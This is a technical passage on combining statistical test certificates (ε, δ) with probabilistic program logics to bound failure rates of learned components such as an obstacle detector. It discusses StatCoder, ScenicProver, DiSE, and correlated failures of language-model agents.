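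The sets A must also account for the correct answer. A grey shape that is usually mist in one town may usually be a wall in another, so the detector's failure rate can change even though the images look the same. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compares shifts in the inputs with shifts in the correct answers, for classifiers that may decline to answer. When 30% of requests were outside the system's scope, accuracy on the requests it answered fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data by the exact change in frequencies restored accuracy to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the correct answers changed but the inputs did not, reweighting by input frequencies could not correct for this. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% shift of this kind within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

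*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) argues that probabilistic guarantees must keep their assumptions about the input distribution when engineers combine them. An aHL index is only a number, so it cannot record an assumption. The limit on κ must therefore go in the precondition of the call, where the rest of the proof must establish it.

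### Certifying the component where it is used

A team that cannot justify a value of κ can collect its test data from the program itself. In StatCoder, the examples are inputs to the whole program, and the tool sets the thresholds of inner components first. Each component is therefore tested on inputs that have already passed through the code before it. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, do this for a control loop. They record whole runs under a fixed controller and treat each run as one draw. They also compute separate error bounds for different regions of the system's state, because an average over all states would hide problems specific to one region, such as a camera that may blur at high speed.

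The certificate then applies only to that controller. If the engineers use the measured error to improve the controller, they change the distribution of the runs and lose the guarantee. For vehicles that react to one another, Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, address this problem by collecting new data and recalibrating after each change. The process settles on a stable distribution if the safety distance and the vehicles' behaviour respond weakly enough to each other. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead enlarge the margin at each update by a bound on how much the new controller can increase the model's error. This keeps the guarantee valid, with confidence 1−δ, at every update, but the bound given by their general formula grows exponentially with the length of a run.

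Dixit and colleagues make the guarantee independent of the controller. For each calibration room, they find the margin the boxes need to cover all chairs from every position in a fixed set that the planner may use. With probability at least 1−ε over new rooms, the boxes are right from all these positions. This fits the form of a judgment well, since the program draws the room once and the guarantee covers every later memory. The method required a margin of 0.73 metres, compared with 0.02 metres for the averaged version. The robot avoided collisions in 90% of the real trials. The method assumes that the obstacles don't move.

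### Bounds computed from the data

The failure-free test fixes ε in advance, but when ε is a Clopper–Pearson bound, it rises with the number of failures and reaches 1 when every test fails. An aHL index is a constant, so only an index of 1 is at least as large as ε for all possible test data.

The 99% confidence applies to the rule that turns failure counts into bounds, not to any particular bound the rule produces. In the statement Pr over data [ r(f) ≤ ε ] ≥ 0.99, ε varies with the data. If the team sees one failure among the 4,603 images and then writes the resulting bound into the proof, it would use 0.00144 for each call and 0.0144 for ten. But once 0.00144 replaces ε, the bracket contains only two fixed numbers, so its probability is either 0 or 1.

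The team can avoid a varying ε by deciding beforehand how many failures to accept. Bastani's formula allows up to k failures if the Clopper–Pearson bound after k failures is still at most ε. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the tester can accept one failure once n reaches 6,636. StatCoder uses this formula to choose a threshold from the data, which keeps the failure rate in the specification constant but makes the finished program depend on the data. StatCoder can also keep the threshold fixed and compute ε from the data with Hoeffding's inequality. The main guarantee holds only if the examples that set these values are separate from those used to design the rest of the program.

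The variable credits of Eris don't help here, because they depend on values the program computes. A program that only runs the finished detector does not compute ε, since the test took place before the program started.

### What accounting for δ can repair

If the team had unlimited test data and learned r(f) exactly, the certificate would be true, ε would be a known constant, and δ would be 0. This would remove two of the mismatches with the logic, the risk of a false certificate and the dependence of ε on the data. With finite data, both reduce to the event that r(f) exceeds the ε computed from the data. This event has probability at most δ over the test data, whether or not ε varies, so a method that accounts for it correctly resolves both mismatches.

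Even with unlimited data, the bare call would always fail when started from a memory that holds the wrong image, and the parking program would be wrong on half of its second images. Changing how δ is handled fixes neither problem. The team has to include the draw of the image in the program, and then either justify a value of κ or obtain a guarantee that covers the inputs the program produces. For ten calls with κ = 5, the team can then prove that the index 0.05 is valid if r(f) ≤ 0.001, and δ concerns only whether that condition is true.

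## Adding δ to the error budget

The team can prove that ten calls to the detector have index 0.01 if r(f) ≤ 0.001. The only evidence for this condition is a test, and for a detector just above the limit, about 1% of possible test sets lead to a false certificate. A program logic can account for this risk if the test is part of the program. The test data are then a random draw like any other, and δ is the index of one stage.

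### Testing and deployment as one program

The combined program has three steps:

1. Draw n images from the operating distribution, together with their right answers.
2. Run f on all of them, and set the variable *pass* to true if f makes no mistake.
3. If *pass* is true, call f on K new images from the operating distribution. Otherwise, stop.

The postcondition is "*pass* is false, or all K answers are right". A detector that fails the test is never used, so it cannot cause a failure.

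As before, w stands for the unknown operating distribution and r_w(f) for the detector's failure rate under it. The formula r_w(f) ≤ ε is either true or false in each single memory, so the proof can use it like any other formula between the test and the calls. Let Θ be the formula "*pass* is false, or r_w(f) ≤ ε".

For steps 1 and 2, the proof needs the judgment that Θ fails with probability at most δ from any starting memory. If r_w(f) ≤ ε, then Θ holds regardless of the data. If r_w(f) > ε, then Θ fails only if f passes all n tests, which happens with probability less than (1−ε)^n ≤ δ. The sampling rule turns this calculation into a judgment with index δ, and running the detector on the images adds nothing to the index.

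Step 3 starts from a memory that satisfies Θ. If *pass* is false, the program stops and the postcondition holds with index 0, which the weakening rule raises to Kε. If *pass* is true, Θ gives r_w(f) ≤ ε, and each call has the index ε. The calls change neither w nor f, so the frame rule keeps r_w(f) ≤ ε available for the next call at no cost. The loop rule then gives Kε, and the conditional rule joins the two branches. Finally, the sequence rule adds the indices of the test and the calls:

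δ + Kε = 0.01 + 10 × 0.001 = 0.02.

The index grows as follows when the detector passes:

| Point in the program | What the proof may assume | Index so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | 0 |
| After the test | r_w(f) ≤ 0.001 | 0.010 |
| After the first call | the same, and the first answer is right | 0.011 |
| After the tenth call | the same, and all ten answers are right | 0.020 |

If the ten images depend on one another, the program can draw them all at once from their joint distribution, and the total is still 0.02. If the program influences its own inputs and κ = 5 at every call, the calls contribute 0.05 and the total is 0.06.

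The proof uses only the rules of Barthe and colleagues, so it doesn't need a formula about how a stored value is distributed, which is the kind of formula Li and colleagues developed Elton for.

### Once per certificate, once per call

A simpler-looking method would add δ to the index of every call. The chance that the certificate is false or a given call fails is at most δ + ε = 0.011, so ten calls would cost

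K(δ + ε) = 10 × 0.011 = 0.11.

This number is a true upper bound on the chance of a wrong answer in the combined program, but it includes the risk of the same false certificate ten times. With 100 calls it reaches 1.1, which is useless, while δ + Kε is 0.11. Moreover, 0.011 is not a valid index for a single call made after the test, because in a memory where the certificate is false and r_w(f) is 0.02, the call fails with probability 0.02. The index 0.011 would be valid for a block that draws new test data, tests the detector again and then makes one call. A program made of ten such blocks does risk a false certificate ten times.

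The difference also matters when one certificate covers several runs of the braking program. Five runs make 50 calls, so the chance of any wrong answer is at most 0.01 + 50 × 0.001 = 0.06. Adding five separate totals of 0.02 would give 0.10.

In an introductory example, a program that counts the people in a list of at most N images, Bastani gives the network's threshold the error ε/N and the failure probability δ/N. Only ε needs to be divided. Each image is a new chance to fail, but the program has a single threshold, chosen once, which meets its specification either for all N images or for none of them. For ten images and overall values of 0.01 for both ε and δ, dividing δ as well would raise the required number of failure-free tests from 4,603 to 6,905. Bastani's general algorithm avoids this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds it has to set, however often the program uses each one.

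### A component fixed before the test

For the obstacle detector, the sum is twice as large as it needs to be. The team finished training the detector before it drew any test data, so the value of r_w(f) is already settled in the starting memory. A proof can treat two kinds of starting memory separately:

- If r_w(f) ≤ ε, the certificate cannot be false. The test adds nothing to the index, and the calls add Kε.
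- If r_w(f) > ε, the detector passes the test with probability at most δ. When it does not pass, the program makes no calls, so nothing further can go wrong. The proof gives up on the runs in which it passes, and the index is δ.

aHL's case-split rule keeps the larger index, which gives

max(δ, Kε) = max(0.01, 0.01) = 0.01.

For any starting memory, the detector is either good enough to make every certificate true or bad enough to make at least one false, but the sum counts both possibilities.

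The program deploys the detector after n tests without a failure. This rule does not depend on ε or δ, so the person writing the proof can choose any ε and set δ = (1−ε)^n. Raising ε increases Kε and lowering it increases δ, so the bound, which is the larger of the two, is smallest when they are equal. With ten calls, 4,603 tests happen to make them equal already. For a single call, they are equal at ε ≈ 0.0014, and choosing that ε lowers the bound from 0.01 to 0.0014.

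### When the data choose the component

The case split fails if the test data also influence which component the program uses. Bastani's StatCoder, for instance, uses its examples to set a network's threshold. The failure rate then depends on the threshold, which is not set until the program has drawn the data. From the same starting memory, the data can lead to a good or a bad threshold, so the precondition cannot separate the two cases. The proof through Θ still works, but with r_w applied to the finished component, because the sequence rule requires Θ to hold only after the test stage.

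A contrived example shows that no proof can do much better from δ, ε and K alone. Suppose a team has two detectors. One has a failure rate of exactly 0.001 and the other is always wrong. A selection procedure computes a checksum of the data and picks the bad detector for 1% of all possible data sets. This procedure is absurd, but it satisfies the definition of a PAC guarantee, since the chosen detector has a failure rate above 0.001 with probability only 0.01. Suppose also that the good detector never errs twice in the same ten images, so that it makes a mistake somewhere in 1% of runs. The probability of a wrong answer is then

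0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199,

which is almost the full sum of 0.02 and about twice the maximum. Real selection procedures don't behave like this, and a bound that uses more information about the procedure can be much smaller.

### The best split for a threshold

Suppose the detector gives each image a score between 0 and 1, where a low score indicates high confidence that an obstacle is present. The program reports an obstacle if the score is at most a threshold t. To set t, the team draws n = 4,603 images that contain an obstacle and uses their largest score. A failure is now a missed obstacle, P is the distribution of images that contain an obstacle, and K counts the calls on such images. False alarms don't count as failures.

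To find δ, consider the score that a fraction ε of all obstacle images exceed. The miss rate at t is greater than ε only if t lies below this score, and since t is the largest of the n scores, all n of them must lie below it. For continuous scores this has probability

δ = (1 − ε)^n.

On a computer, scores can take only finitely many values, and ties between them can only make the probability smaller.

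The threshold is the same whatever ε the proof uses. The best bound therefore comes from the ε that minimises

(1 − ε)^n + Kε.

Setting the derivative to zero gives n(1−ε)^(n−1) = K. For large n this means that δ is about K/n and ε is about ln(n/K)/n, so the smallest total is about

(K/n) · (1 + ln(n/K)).

| Calls K | Best ε | Best δ | Best total δ + Kε | Total with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
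| 1 | 0.00183 | 0.0002 | 0.0020 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.00133 | 0.0022 | 0.0155 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.00083 | 0.0217 | 0.105 | 0.110 |

With few calls, most of the original total came from δ, so accepting a larger ε in return for a much smaller δ lowers the total. Multiplying ε by 1.83 divides δ by nearly fifty, because δ falls exponentially as ε rises. With 100 calls, the calls contribute most of the total, and the best split shifts towards a smaller ε and a larger δ.

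A team that needs a total of 0.01 for ten calls can use the same formula to decide how many images to collect. About 7,640 are enough, whereas splitting the total equally between δ and 10ε, with δ = 0.005 and ε = 0.0005, would take 10,594.

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, StatCoder would choose practically the same threshold as with the better pair. Its formula allows no mistakes on 4,603 examples at these values, so it takes the largest score and adds a positive margin of any size. Its specification would support a total of 0.02 for ten calls, while the better pair supports 0.0155 on the same data. However, the largest score may come from a single strange image, and a threshold high enough for that image could cause many false alarms. Bastani accepts this kind of drawback because a detector that always reports a person never misses one. With more data, the formula permits a few mistakes, so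 StatCoder can ignore the strangest images.

### Why δ cannot wait for the data

The best pair depends only on n and K, so the team can compute it before drawing any images. This differs from choosing δ after seeing the results. For example, suppose the team modifies the ordinary failure-free test so that it deploys the detector after zero or one failure, and records whichever δ the result supports for ε = 0.001. With 4,603 tests, δ is 0.01 after no failures and 0.056 after one.

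A detector just above the limit passes if it fails no tests, which has probability 0.01, or if it fails one, which has probability 0.046. The test stage therefore has index 0.056, and the 0.01 that the team writes into the proof when no test fails is too small. The index depends on the whole procedure, including what the team would have done with other data. If the team were willing to accept any δ, it would deploy every bad detector, and the only valid index would be 1.

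The number of tests can depend on the data if the statistical method allows it. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, describe DiSE, a tool that estimates how often a program satisfies a given condition. It divides the possible inputs into regions, uses an automatic solver to settle whole regions at once and runs the program on random inputs in the rest. The user fixes δ at the start, and the resulting interval contains the true rate with probability at least 1−δ, even if the tool stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough. This guarantee, which Chow–Robbins stopping lacks, holds because DiSE uses bounds that are valid at all sample sizes simultaneously and splits δ among the regions, whose maximum number is also fixed in advance. Ray and Thakkar take the probability over the sampled inputs and the tool's random choices, so this interval can replace the failure-free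 test in the combined program.

DiSE can also reduce the number of tests needed for a small ε. In one example from the DiSE paper, a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.57% of use. A single call to the solver shows that all smaller inputs are safe. An overall failure rate of 0.001 then means a rate of about 17.5% among the remaining inputs. By the failure-free formula, 24 tests drawn from those inputs would be enough for δ = 0.01, compared with 4,603 drawn from all inputs. The tool works on programs with whole-number inputs from a known distribution, so it could not do this for the detector's camera images.

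### The proof with error credits

The combined program also draws the test data, so a proof can use Eris's variable credits to give different test results different amounts of credit. Variable credits did not help when the program contained only the finished detector.

Eris's basic sampling rule covers only uniform draws of whole numbers, while the detector needs draws from P_w. Marionneau, Sassus Bourda and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Specifications and Implementations of Random Samplers in Higher-Order Separation Logic*, extend the rule to programs that sample from other discrete distributions. If a program returns the value v with probability μ(v), the proof may assign F(v) credits to each v, provided that it starts with the average

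Σ μ(v) · F(v).

A rule that lets a proof use credit only to exclude a result would be too weak, as in the earlier example with two draws from 0 to 3. In a similar example by Marionneau and colleagues, such a rule needs 1/3 of a credit, while the averaging rule needs 1/9.

Marionneau and colleagues also define an abstract interface for samplers, so that a proof about a larger program applies to any sampler that satisfies the interface. This suits the detector, since nobody can write code that samples from the real operating distribution. The team can assume a sampler for P_w that obeys the averaging rule and prove the rest from that assumption. The assumption is strong, because if a program provably satisfies the rule in the total-correctness version of Eris, its results follow the distribution μ exactly.

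For a detector fixed in advance, the proof again distinguishes good from bad detectors, but starts with ↯(0.01) in both cases. A good detector needs no credits for the test and spends 0.001 at each of the ten calls. For a bad detector, the proof spends everything on the test. Whenever a test fails, it assigns 0 credits, because the program will not deploy the detector. Whenever a test succeeds, it divides its credits by 1 − r_w(f). The average stays the same, since

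(1 − r) · c/(1 − r) + r · 0 = c,

where c is the number of credits before the test and r is the failure rate. For a detector just above the limit, 0.01 credits grow to about 0.1 after 2,300 successes and to 1 after 4,603. A full credit closes the case. Worse detectors reach a full credit sooner, and the proof can discard the surplus. Eris thus gives the same bound as aHL's case split, max(δ, Kε).

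For a threshold chosen from the data, Eris can give a smaller error bound than aHL. A proof that reproduces the sum splits ↯(δ + Kε) into ↯(δ), which is used to exclude the data that lead to a false certificate, and ↯(Kε), which is kept for the calls. This wastes some credits, because ↯(Kε) is never used for the excluded data. Assigning 1 credit to the excluded data and Kε to the rest requires only δ + (1−δ)Kε. With K = 10, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.0199, exactly the failure probability of the contrived selection procedure.

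A larger saving comes from grading the thresholds by their miss rates. For the largest of 4,603 scores and ten calls, the proof could assign credits like this:

| Miss rate at the chosen threshold | Probability over the test data | Credits for the calls | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.0005 | 0.900 | 0.005 | 0.0045 |
| Between 0.0005 and 0.0015 | 0.099 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
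| Above 0.0015 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0010 |

The average is 0.0070, less than half the 0.0155 that aHL needs with the best split. The probabilities in the table follow from (1−ε)^n and are the same for every continuous distribution of scores, so the team doesn't need to know P. It also doesn't need to know which row its threshold belongs to, because the credits exist only in the proof. aHL requires the calls after the test to have a single index that covers every threshold the proof has not excluded. Finer grades would lower the average further, and assigning each threshold K times its own miss rate leads to a bound with no separate δ.

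A proof that treats scores as real numbers needs an integral instead of the sum. *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* derives a rule that uses an integral and applies it to a program that returns the larger of two random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. The result has density 2x. The threshold problem with n = 2 has this form, since any continuous score becomes uniform after a suitable change of scale. For n scores, the largest has density n·x^(n−1), and integrating that density from 0 to 1−ε gives (1−ε)^n, the δ used above.

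### A probability over testing and use

All these bounds concern a joint probability, which covers the test data and the later images together. For the detector, the general result is

The probability, over the test data and later images, that the program deploys f and at least one of K answers is wrong is at most δ + Kε.

The bound holds for every operating distribution if the test images are independent draws from that distribution and the later inputs satisfy the conditions for the index Kε. If f is fixed before the test, max(δ, Kε) can replace the right-hand side.

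Suppose 1,000 teams each draw their own data, test a detector and use it for ten calls if it passes. With the bound of 0.02, the expected number of teams that deploy a detector and then get a wrong answer is at most 20. Every team that rejects its detector counts as a success.

The bound therefore does not limit the failure rate among the detectors that pass. If every team tested a detector with r(f) = 0.002, only about one in 10,000 would deploy it. Each of those teams would get a wrong answer in its ten calls with probability up to 0.02, twice the 0.01 that a true certificate would allow. The probability that a team both deploys the detector and gets a wrong answer would be at most about 0.000002, because nearly all the teams would stop after the test.

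## Keeping δ outside the logic when there are several certificates

With the combined program, the risk of a false certificate becomes part of the index in the proof. A team can instead leave the logic unchanged, treat each certificate as a hypothesis, and prove what follows. It separately calculates how likely the tests are to have produced a false certificate. The result has two numbers, an index for the program and a confidence for the tests.

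### Certificates as hypotheses

Suppose the braking program also uses a network that estimates the vehicle's speed and a brake controller learned from data. The team puts each component through its own failure-free test:

| Component | Calls per run | ε | δ | Tests without a failure | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detector | 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 4,603 | 0.010 |
| Speed estimator | 10 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 23,024 | 0.002 |
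| Brake controller | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 4,603 | 0.001 |

Let Hᵢ be the formula "the failure rate of component i is at most εᵢ". Each Hᵢ can stand in a precondition, as r_w(f) ≤ ε did for the detector alone. If the program c brakes correctly whenever every call succeeds, the usual rules give

⊢0.013 c : Φ and H₁ and H₂ and H₃ ⇒ the vehicle brakes correctly.

This judgment is a theorem, and no test result can make it false. The test data matter only when the team drops the three hypotheses and asserts the bound of 0.013 for the real components. That bound can be wrong only if at least one hypothesis is false, because the logic is sound. For m certificates,

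Pr over data [ the bound is wrong ] ≤ Pr over data [ some certificate is false ] ≤ δ₁ + … + δₘ.

The last step is a union bound over the tests, which holds even if the tests share data. The derived bound is valid with probability at least 1 − Σδᵢ, which is 97% here. As in the combined program, each certificate's δᵢ is counted once, however often the proof uses the certificate.

Raising the total confidence to 99% takes only about 24% more tests per component. With δ = 0.01/3 for each of the three components, the detector needs 5,701 tests instead of 4,603.

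The method also works when the bounds depend on the data, even though an aHL index cannot. The team proves the judgment once for arbitrary ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃, with index 10ε₁ + 10ε₂ + ε₃, and inserts the Clopper–Pearson bounds after the tests. If the detector fails once in its 4,603 tests, ε₁ is 0.00144 and the index becomes 0.0174. The confidence is still 97%, because it applies to the whole procedure of testing and then deriving the judgment.

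The program now has a guarantee of the same form as a component's certificate, so a larger system can use it as a component. If it does, the team should pass on the list of hypotheses as well as the total δ. Suppose one subsystem relies on the detector and the speed estimator, another relies on the detector and the brake controller, and each certificate has δ = 1%. Each subsystem then has a confidence of 98%. Adding the two subsystems' δs gives a confidence of 96% for both together, but this counts the detector's certificate twice. Counting each of the three certificates once gives 97%.

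Some hypotheses have no δ. If the proof assumes κ = 5 for the detector's inputs, no test on images from P supports that value, so it remains an assumption of the final result. A team that wants a single number can still add the index to Σδᵢ. For the three components the sum is 0.043, which bounds the joint probability as δ + Kε does.

### StatCoder's specifications inside the program

StatCoder (Bastani, 2021) writes such hypotheses into the program. An annotation on each comparison between a network's score and a threshold gives the property that the comparison stands for and the comparison's allowed error ε. For a person detector, the property is "the image contains a person". StatCoder evaluates the property on labelled examples when it sets the threshold. The finished program has no labels, so it uses the comparison instead.

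The annotation also specifies which inputs the error rate is measured over. A conditional guarantee limits the share of images containing a person in which the detector misses the person, while an implication guarantee limits the share of all images that contain a person and are missed. If only 2% of images contain a person, a detector can miss every one of them and still satisfy an implication guarantee with ε = 0.05. The implication guarantee is still the right one for a union bound over calls, which needs the overall probability that a call goes wrong, but a safety engineer would usually want the conditional guarantee as well.

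To set a threshold from n examples, StatCoder finds the largest k for which

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ.

The left side is the probability that a component with failure rate exactly ε makes at most k mistakes on n examples. StatCoder then takes the lowest threshold that gives at most k mistakes and adds a small margin. For ε = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and 20,000 examples, k is 9.

The argument for the largest score also works when k mistakes are allowed. Every threshold with too high a failure rate lies below the score that a fraction ε of future inputs exceed, so StatCoder can choose such a threshold only if at most k examples exceed that score. Because this is a single event, StatCoder can choose among infinitely many thresholds without dividing δ among them.

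If the program has m thresholds to set, StatCoder uses δ/m for each, and a union bound gives confidence 1−δ that all of them meet their specifications. Bastani's introductory example also divides by the list length N. A single threshold does not need this further division, but it becomes necessary if StatCoder sets a separate threshold for each position in the list, or if the positions have different distributions and each needs its own certificate. Bastani's synthesis algorithm unrolls every loop over a list into N copies of its body, so m grows with N unless the copies share one threshold.

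The union bound over thresholds doesn't require independent tests, but each test needs examples that were not used to build the component under test. StatCoder does not fully ensure this when one component contains another, because it sets all thresholds from the same examples, starting with the innermost. In one of Bastani's case studies, a fast network screens images for a slower, more accurate one. StatCoder sets the fast network's threshold so that the network agrees with the slow network's positive answers, which depend on a threshold set from the same examples. The theorem for a single threshold assumes independent scores, so it does not apply directly to the fast network's threshold. The effect is probably small, because only one number passes from one step to the next. Using separate examples for each level of nesting would remove it.

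Each use of a component adds its ε to the total error. StatCoder counts how often each component would run on a list of maximum length, multiplies each count by the component's ε, and requires the sum to stay within the overall ε. It tries several ways of dividing the overall ε among the components and keeps the one that makes the program answer most often. If the maximum length is unknown, StatCoder can estimate one from data by treating it as another threshold. Half of the overall ε then covers lists longer than the estimate. The same method could certify K for a braking program whose number of calls varies, but it would add one more hypothesis, which needs its own share of δ.

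Bastani tested the tool on 20 programs that process lists of up to three handwritten digits, and on five programs that find people and cars in photographs. A program may answer "unknown" when a network is not confident enough. The table gives averages over the programs:

| Method | Digits: "unknown" | Digits: wrong | Photographs: "unknown" | Photographs: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatCoder | 1.6% | 0.8% | 29.0% | 6.1% |
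| Equal division of ε | 13.4% | 0.6% | 29.0% | 6.1% |
| No mistakes allowed on the examples | 41.5% | under 0.1% | 92.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall ε | | 5% | | 20% |

No program exceeded its permitted failure rate. The highest rates were 2.6% for digits and 12.4% for photographs. Allowing k mistakes mattered most, since the version with k = 0 was too cautious to be useful on photographs. Changing δ had almost no effect, because the threshold depends on it only logarithmically. These experiments check the failure rates against ε. Checking δ would require repeating the synthesis many times with newly drawn examples and counting how often a program exceeds its permitted failure rate.

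### ScenicProver and the product of confidences

StatCoder relies only on labelled examples as evidence. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that also accepts formal proofs and plain assumptions. The tool uses contracts, each consisting of an assumption and a guarantee about a simulated run. A run satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption does not.

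Every piece of evidence takes the form of a verification procedure, which receives a confidence c and returns a lower bound p on the probability that a run satisfies the contract. The procedure is sound if

Pr [ p ≤ the true probability ] ≥ c.

This is the definition of a certificate, with p = 1 − ε and c = 1 − δ. A procedure based on testing runs a fixed number of simulations and returns a Clopper–Pearson bound. A procedure based on proof returns 1 if the proof checker Lean accepts the proof, and 0 otherwise. For an assumption, the user enters p and c.

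| Step | Resulting bound | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a contract by a weaker one | p | c |
| Require two contracts together | p₁ + p₂ − 1 | c₁ · c₂ |
| Use one contract in cases of probability q and another in the rest | q · p₁ + (1 − q) · p₂ | c₁ · c₂ |

In the second row, the bound is 1 − (ε₁ + ε₂), the union bound again, so it holds however the failures of the two components depend on each other. The confidences multiply because Vin and colleagues assume that all pieces of evidence are independent. Both bounds are then correct with probability at least

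(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) = 1 − δ₁ − δ₂ + δ₁δ₂.

For two certificates, multiplying the confidences gives a total only δ₁δ₂ higher than adding the δs and subtracting the sum from 1. For the three components of the braking program, multiplying gives 97.03% instead of 97%. The difference becomes large only when the total confidence is already poor. With 100 certificates at δ = 0.01, multiplying gives 37% and adding gives 0%.

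Adding is usually the better choice, because the gain from multiplying is so small and the independence assumption is easy to violate. Vin and colleagues point out that one simulated run can provide evidence for every contract on the components involved. If two bounds use the same runs, they are not independent, and the product may slightly overstate the confidence.

Their first case study is an emergency braking system with a radar sensor, a laser sensor and a camera. A filter takes the median of the three distance estimates. Vin and colleagues assume that the radar is accurate when the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide and that the laser is accurate in clear weather. A proof then shows that the median is accurate when both conditions hold, as they do in 35% of the simulated situations. ScenicProver counts these situations as successes and uses its eight hours of simulation on the rest.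 A further assumption, with p = 0.99 and c = 0.999, concerns the brakes.

| | Simulating everything | Using the sensor assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Usable runs | 3,594 | 5,519, of which 3,643 simulated |
| Violations of the perception contract | 220 | 197 |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the whole system | 91.55% | 94.59% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The last two rows follow from the rules, since 0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.9459 and 0.999 × 0.999 is about 0.998.

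However, these counts cast doubt on the sensor assumptions. If perception never failed in the situations covered by the proof, both columns would estimate the same overall failure rate. Instead, perception failed in 6.1% of runs when ScenicProver simulated everything and in 3.6% when it counted the covered situations as successes. A difference this large is very unlikely to arise by chance. The simulated sensors may sometimes break the assumed guarantees, or the two experiments may differ in some other way. Either way, most of the improvement comes from the lower observed failure rate, and only a small part from the larger number of runs. The stated confidence of 99.8% does not account for doubt about the sensor assumptions, which the derivation treats as certain.

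The second case study, a drone that flies along a wall in wind, doesn't have this problem. Assumptions and proofs cover the 53% of situations with good satellite reception and moderate wind. No run failed in either version. Simulating everything produced 1,752 successes and a lower bound of 99.61%. Using the assumptions produced 3,718 successes, 1,738 of them simulated, and a lower bound of 99.81%. Both bounds have a confidence of 99.9%, because each uses a single set of simulations. They match the failure-free formula, in which doubling the number of successes halves ε.

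### Independent data and independent failures

Using independent test data sets affects only how the total δ is calculated. It gives no reason to expect the components to fail independently in use, and the program's failure probability depends on whether they do. For example, two networks may both miss grey cars in fog, even if the team tested each on its own separately drawn images.

The images within one data set must also be independent of each other, or δ may no longer bound the probability that a bad detector passes. In the most extreme case, the team draws one image and copies it 4,603 times. A detector with a failure rate of 0.002 then passes with probability 99.8%, compared with 0.01% if the images were independent.

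For a program that needs every call to succeed, it makes little difference whether failures in use are independent. If ten independent calls each have a failure rate of 0.001, the probability that at least one fails is 0.00996, and the union bound, which doesn't assume independence, gives 0.01. Independence matters much more for backup components. Suppose a vehicle misses an obstacle only if two detectors both fail, and each has a failure rate of 0.001. The vehicle misses one obstacle in a million if the detectors fail independently, but one in a thousand if they fail on the same images.

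Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how strongly such failures coincide for agents based on language models. All three describe themselves as independent researchers in India, and one also gives the affiliation Qualixar. Their agents carried out retail and financial tasks, such as order arithmetic and refund decisions, and fixed program code scored the answers. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another. Both ran the same model in 6,000 of the 18,000 tasks, with these results:

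| Event | Measured | If failures were independent | Upper bound from the two failure rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one agent fails | 40.3% | 61.9% | 76.6% |
| Both agents fail | 36.3% | 14.6% | 37.2% |

Both agents failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. Assuming independence is safe when both agents must succeed (first row), because overlapping failures affect fewer tasks in total, but it is unsafe when one agent is a backup for the other (second row). The agents failed together two and a half times as often as independence predicts, which is nearly the maximum their individual failure rates allow.

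When one agent hands its work to another, a bad result from the first can make the second fail too. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested agents that worked side by side without seeing each other's output, and pairs running the same model still failed together on 83% to 85% of the tasks where either failed. This suggests that two copies of a model are a poor backup for each other. Replacing one agent's model with a different one significantly weakened the association between their failures in all three arrangements tested, but choosing that model from a different company had no consistent further effect. These agents fail on more than a third of their tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence about a detector with a failure rate of 0.001.

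A team with two detectors can avoid the question by testing them as one component. It runs both on the same images and counts only the images on which both fail. If there are none among 4,603 images, the rate of joint failure is at most 0.001 with 99% confidence. Supporting a rate of one in a million would take about 4.6 million images. Multiplying two certified rates of 0.001 gives the same figure without those tests, but relies on the untested assumption that the detectors fail independently.

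For larger groups of agents, Bhardwaj and colleagues use partial measurements to bound the probability of complete success. They compute an interval for each agent's success rate and for the rate at which each pair succeeds together, dividing δ among the intervals. A linear program then finds the lowest probability of complete success consistent with all the intervals. For four agents and 717 tasks, this lower bound was 0.25. Adding the success rates of all groups of three raised it to 0.41, while the observed rate was 0.53. The intervals serve as the hypotheses, and the linear program replaces the proof in the logic.

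### Selection and repeated testing

The sum Σδᵢ includes one term for each certificate the proof uses. This is correct only if the team chose the certificates before it saw the test results.

Suppose the team trains one version of the detector after another, and every version has a failure rate just above 0.001. It tests each version on 4,603 new images and deploys the first one that passes. Each version has a 1% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of M versions passes is

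1 − (1 − 0.01)^M.

After 69 versions this is 50%. The passing test itself looks the same as one from a team that tried only once. The same calculation applies if the team keeps testing a single bad detector on new data until it passes.

The proof for certified hypotheses fails here because the certificate that the program relies on is no longer fixed. With M candidates, the chosen certificate can be false in M ways, so the probability that it is false can approach Mδ. The team has to count every test that could have led to deployment, including the failed ones.

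Reusing the images is worse. If the team retrains the detector on the images it got wrong and then tests it on them again, the detector may have memorised all 4,603 answers. Adjusting δ does not correct this, because the team no longer finalises the detector before drawing its test data.

If the team knows the number of candidates M in advance, it can use δ/M for each candidate. The number of tests per candidate then grows only with the logarithm of M. With 69 candidates, each needs 8,835 failure-free tests instead of 4,603. If the number of attempts has no limit, the team can use δ/(i(i+1)) for attempt i, because these shares add up to δ. The first attempt then needs 5,296 tests and the tenth needs 9,301.

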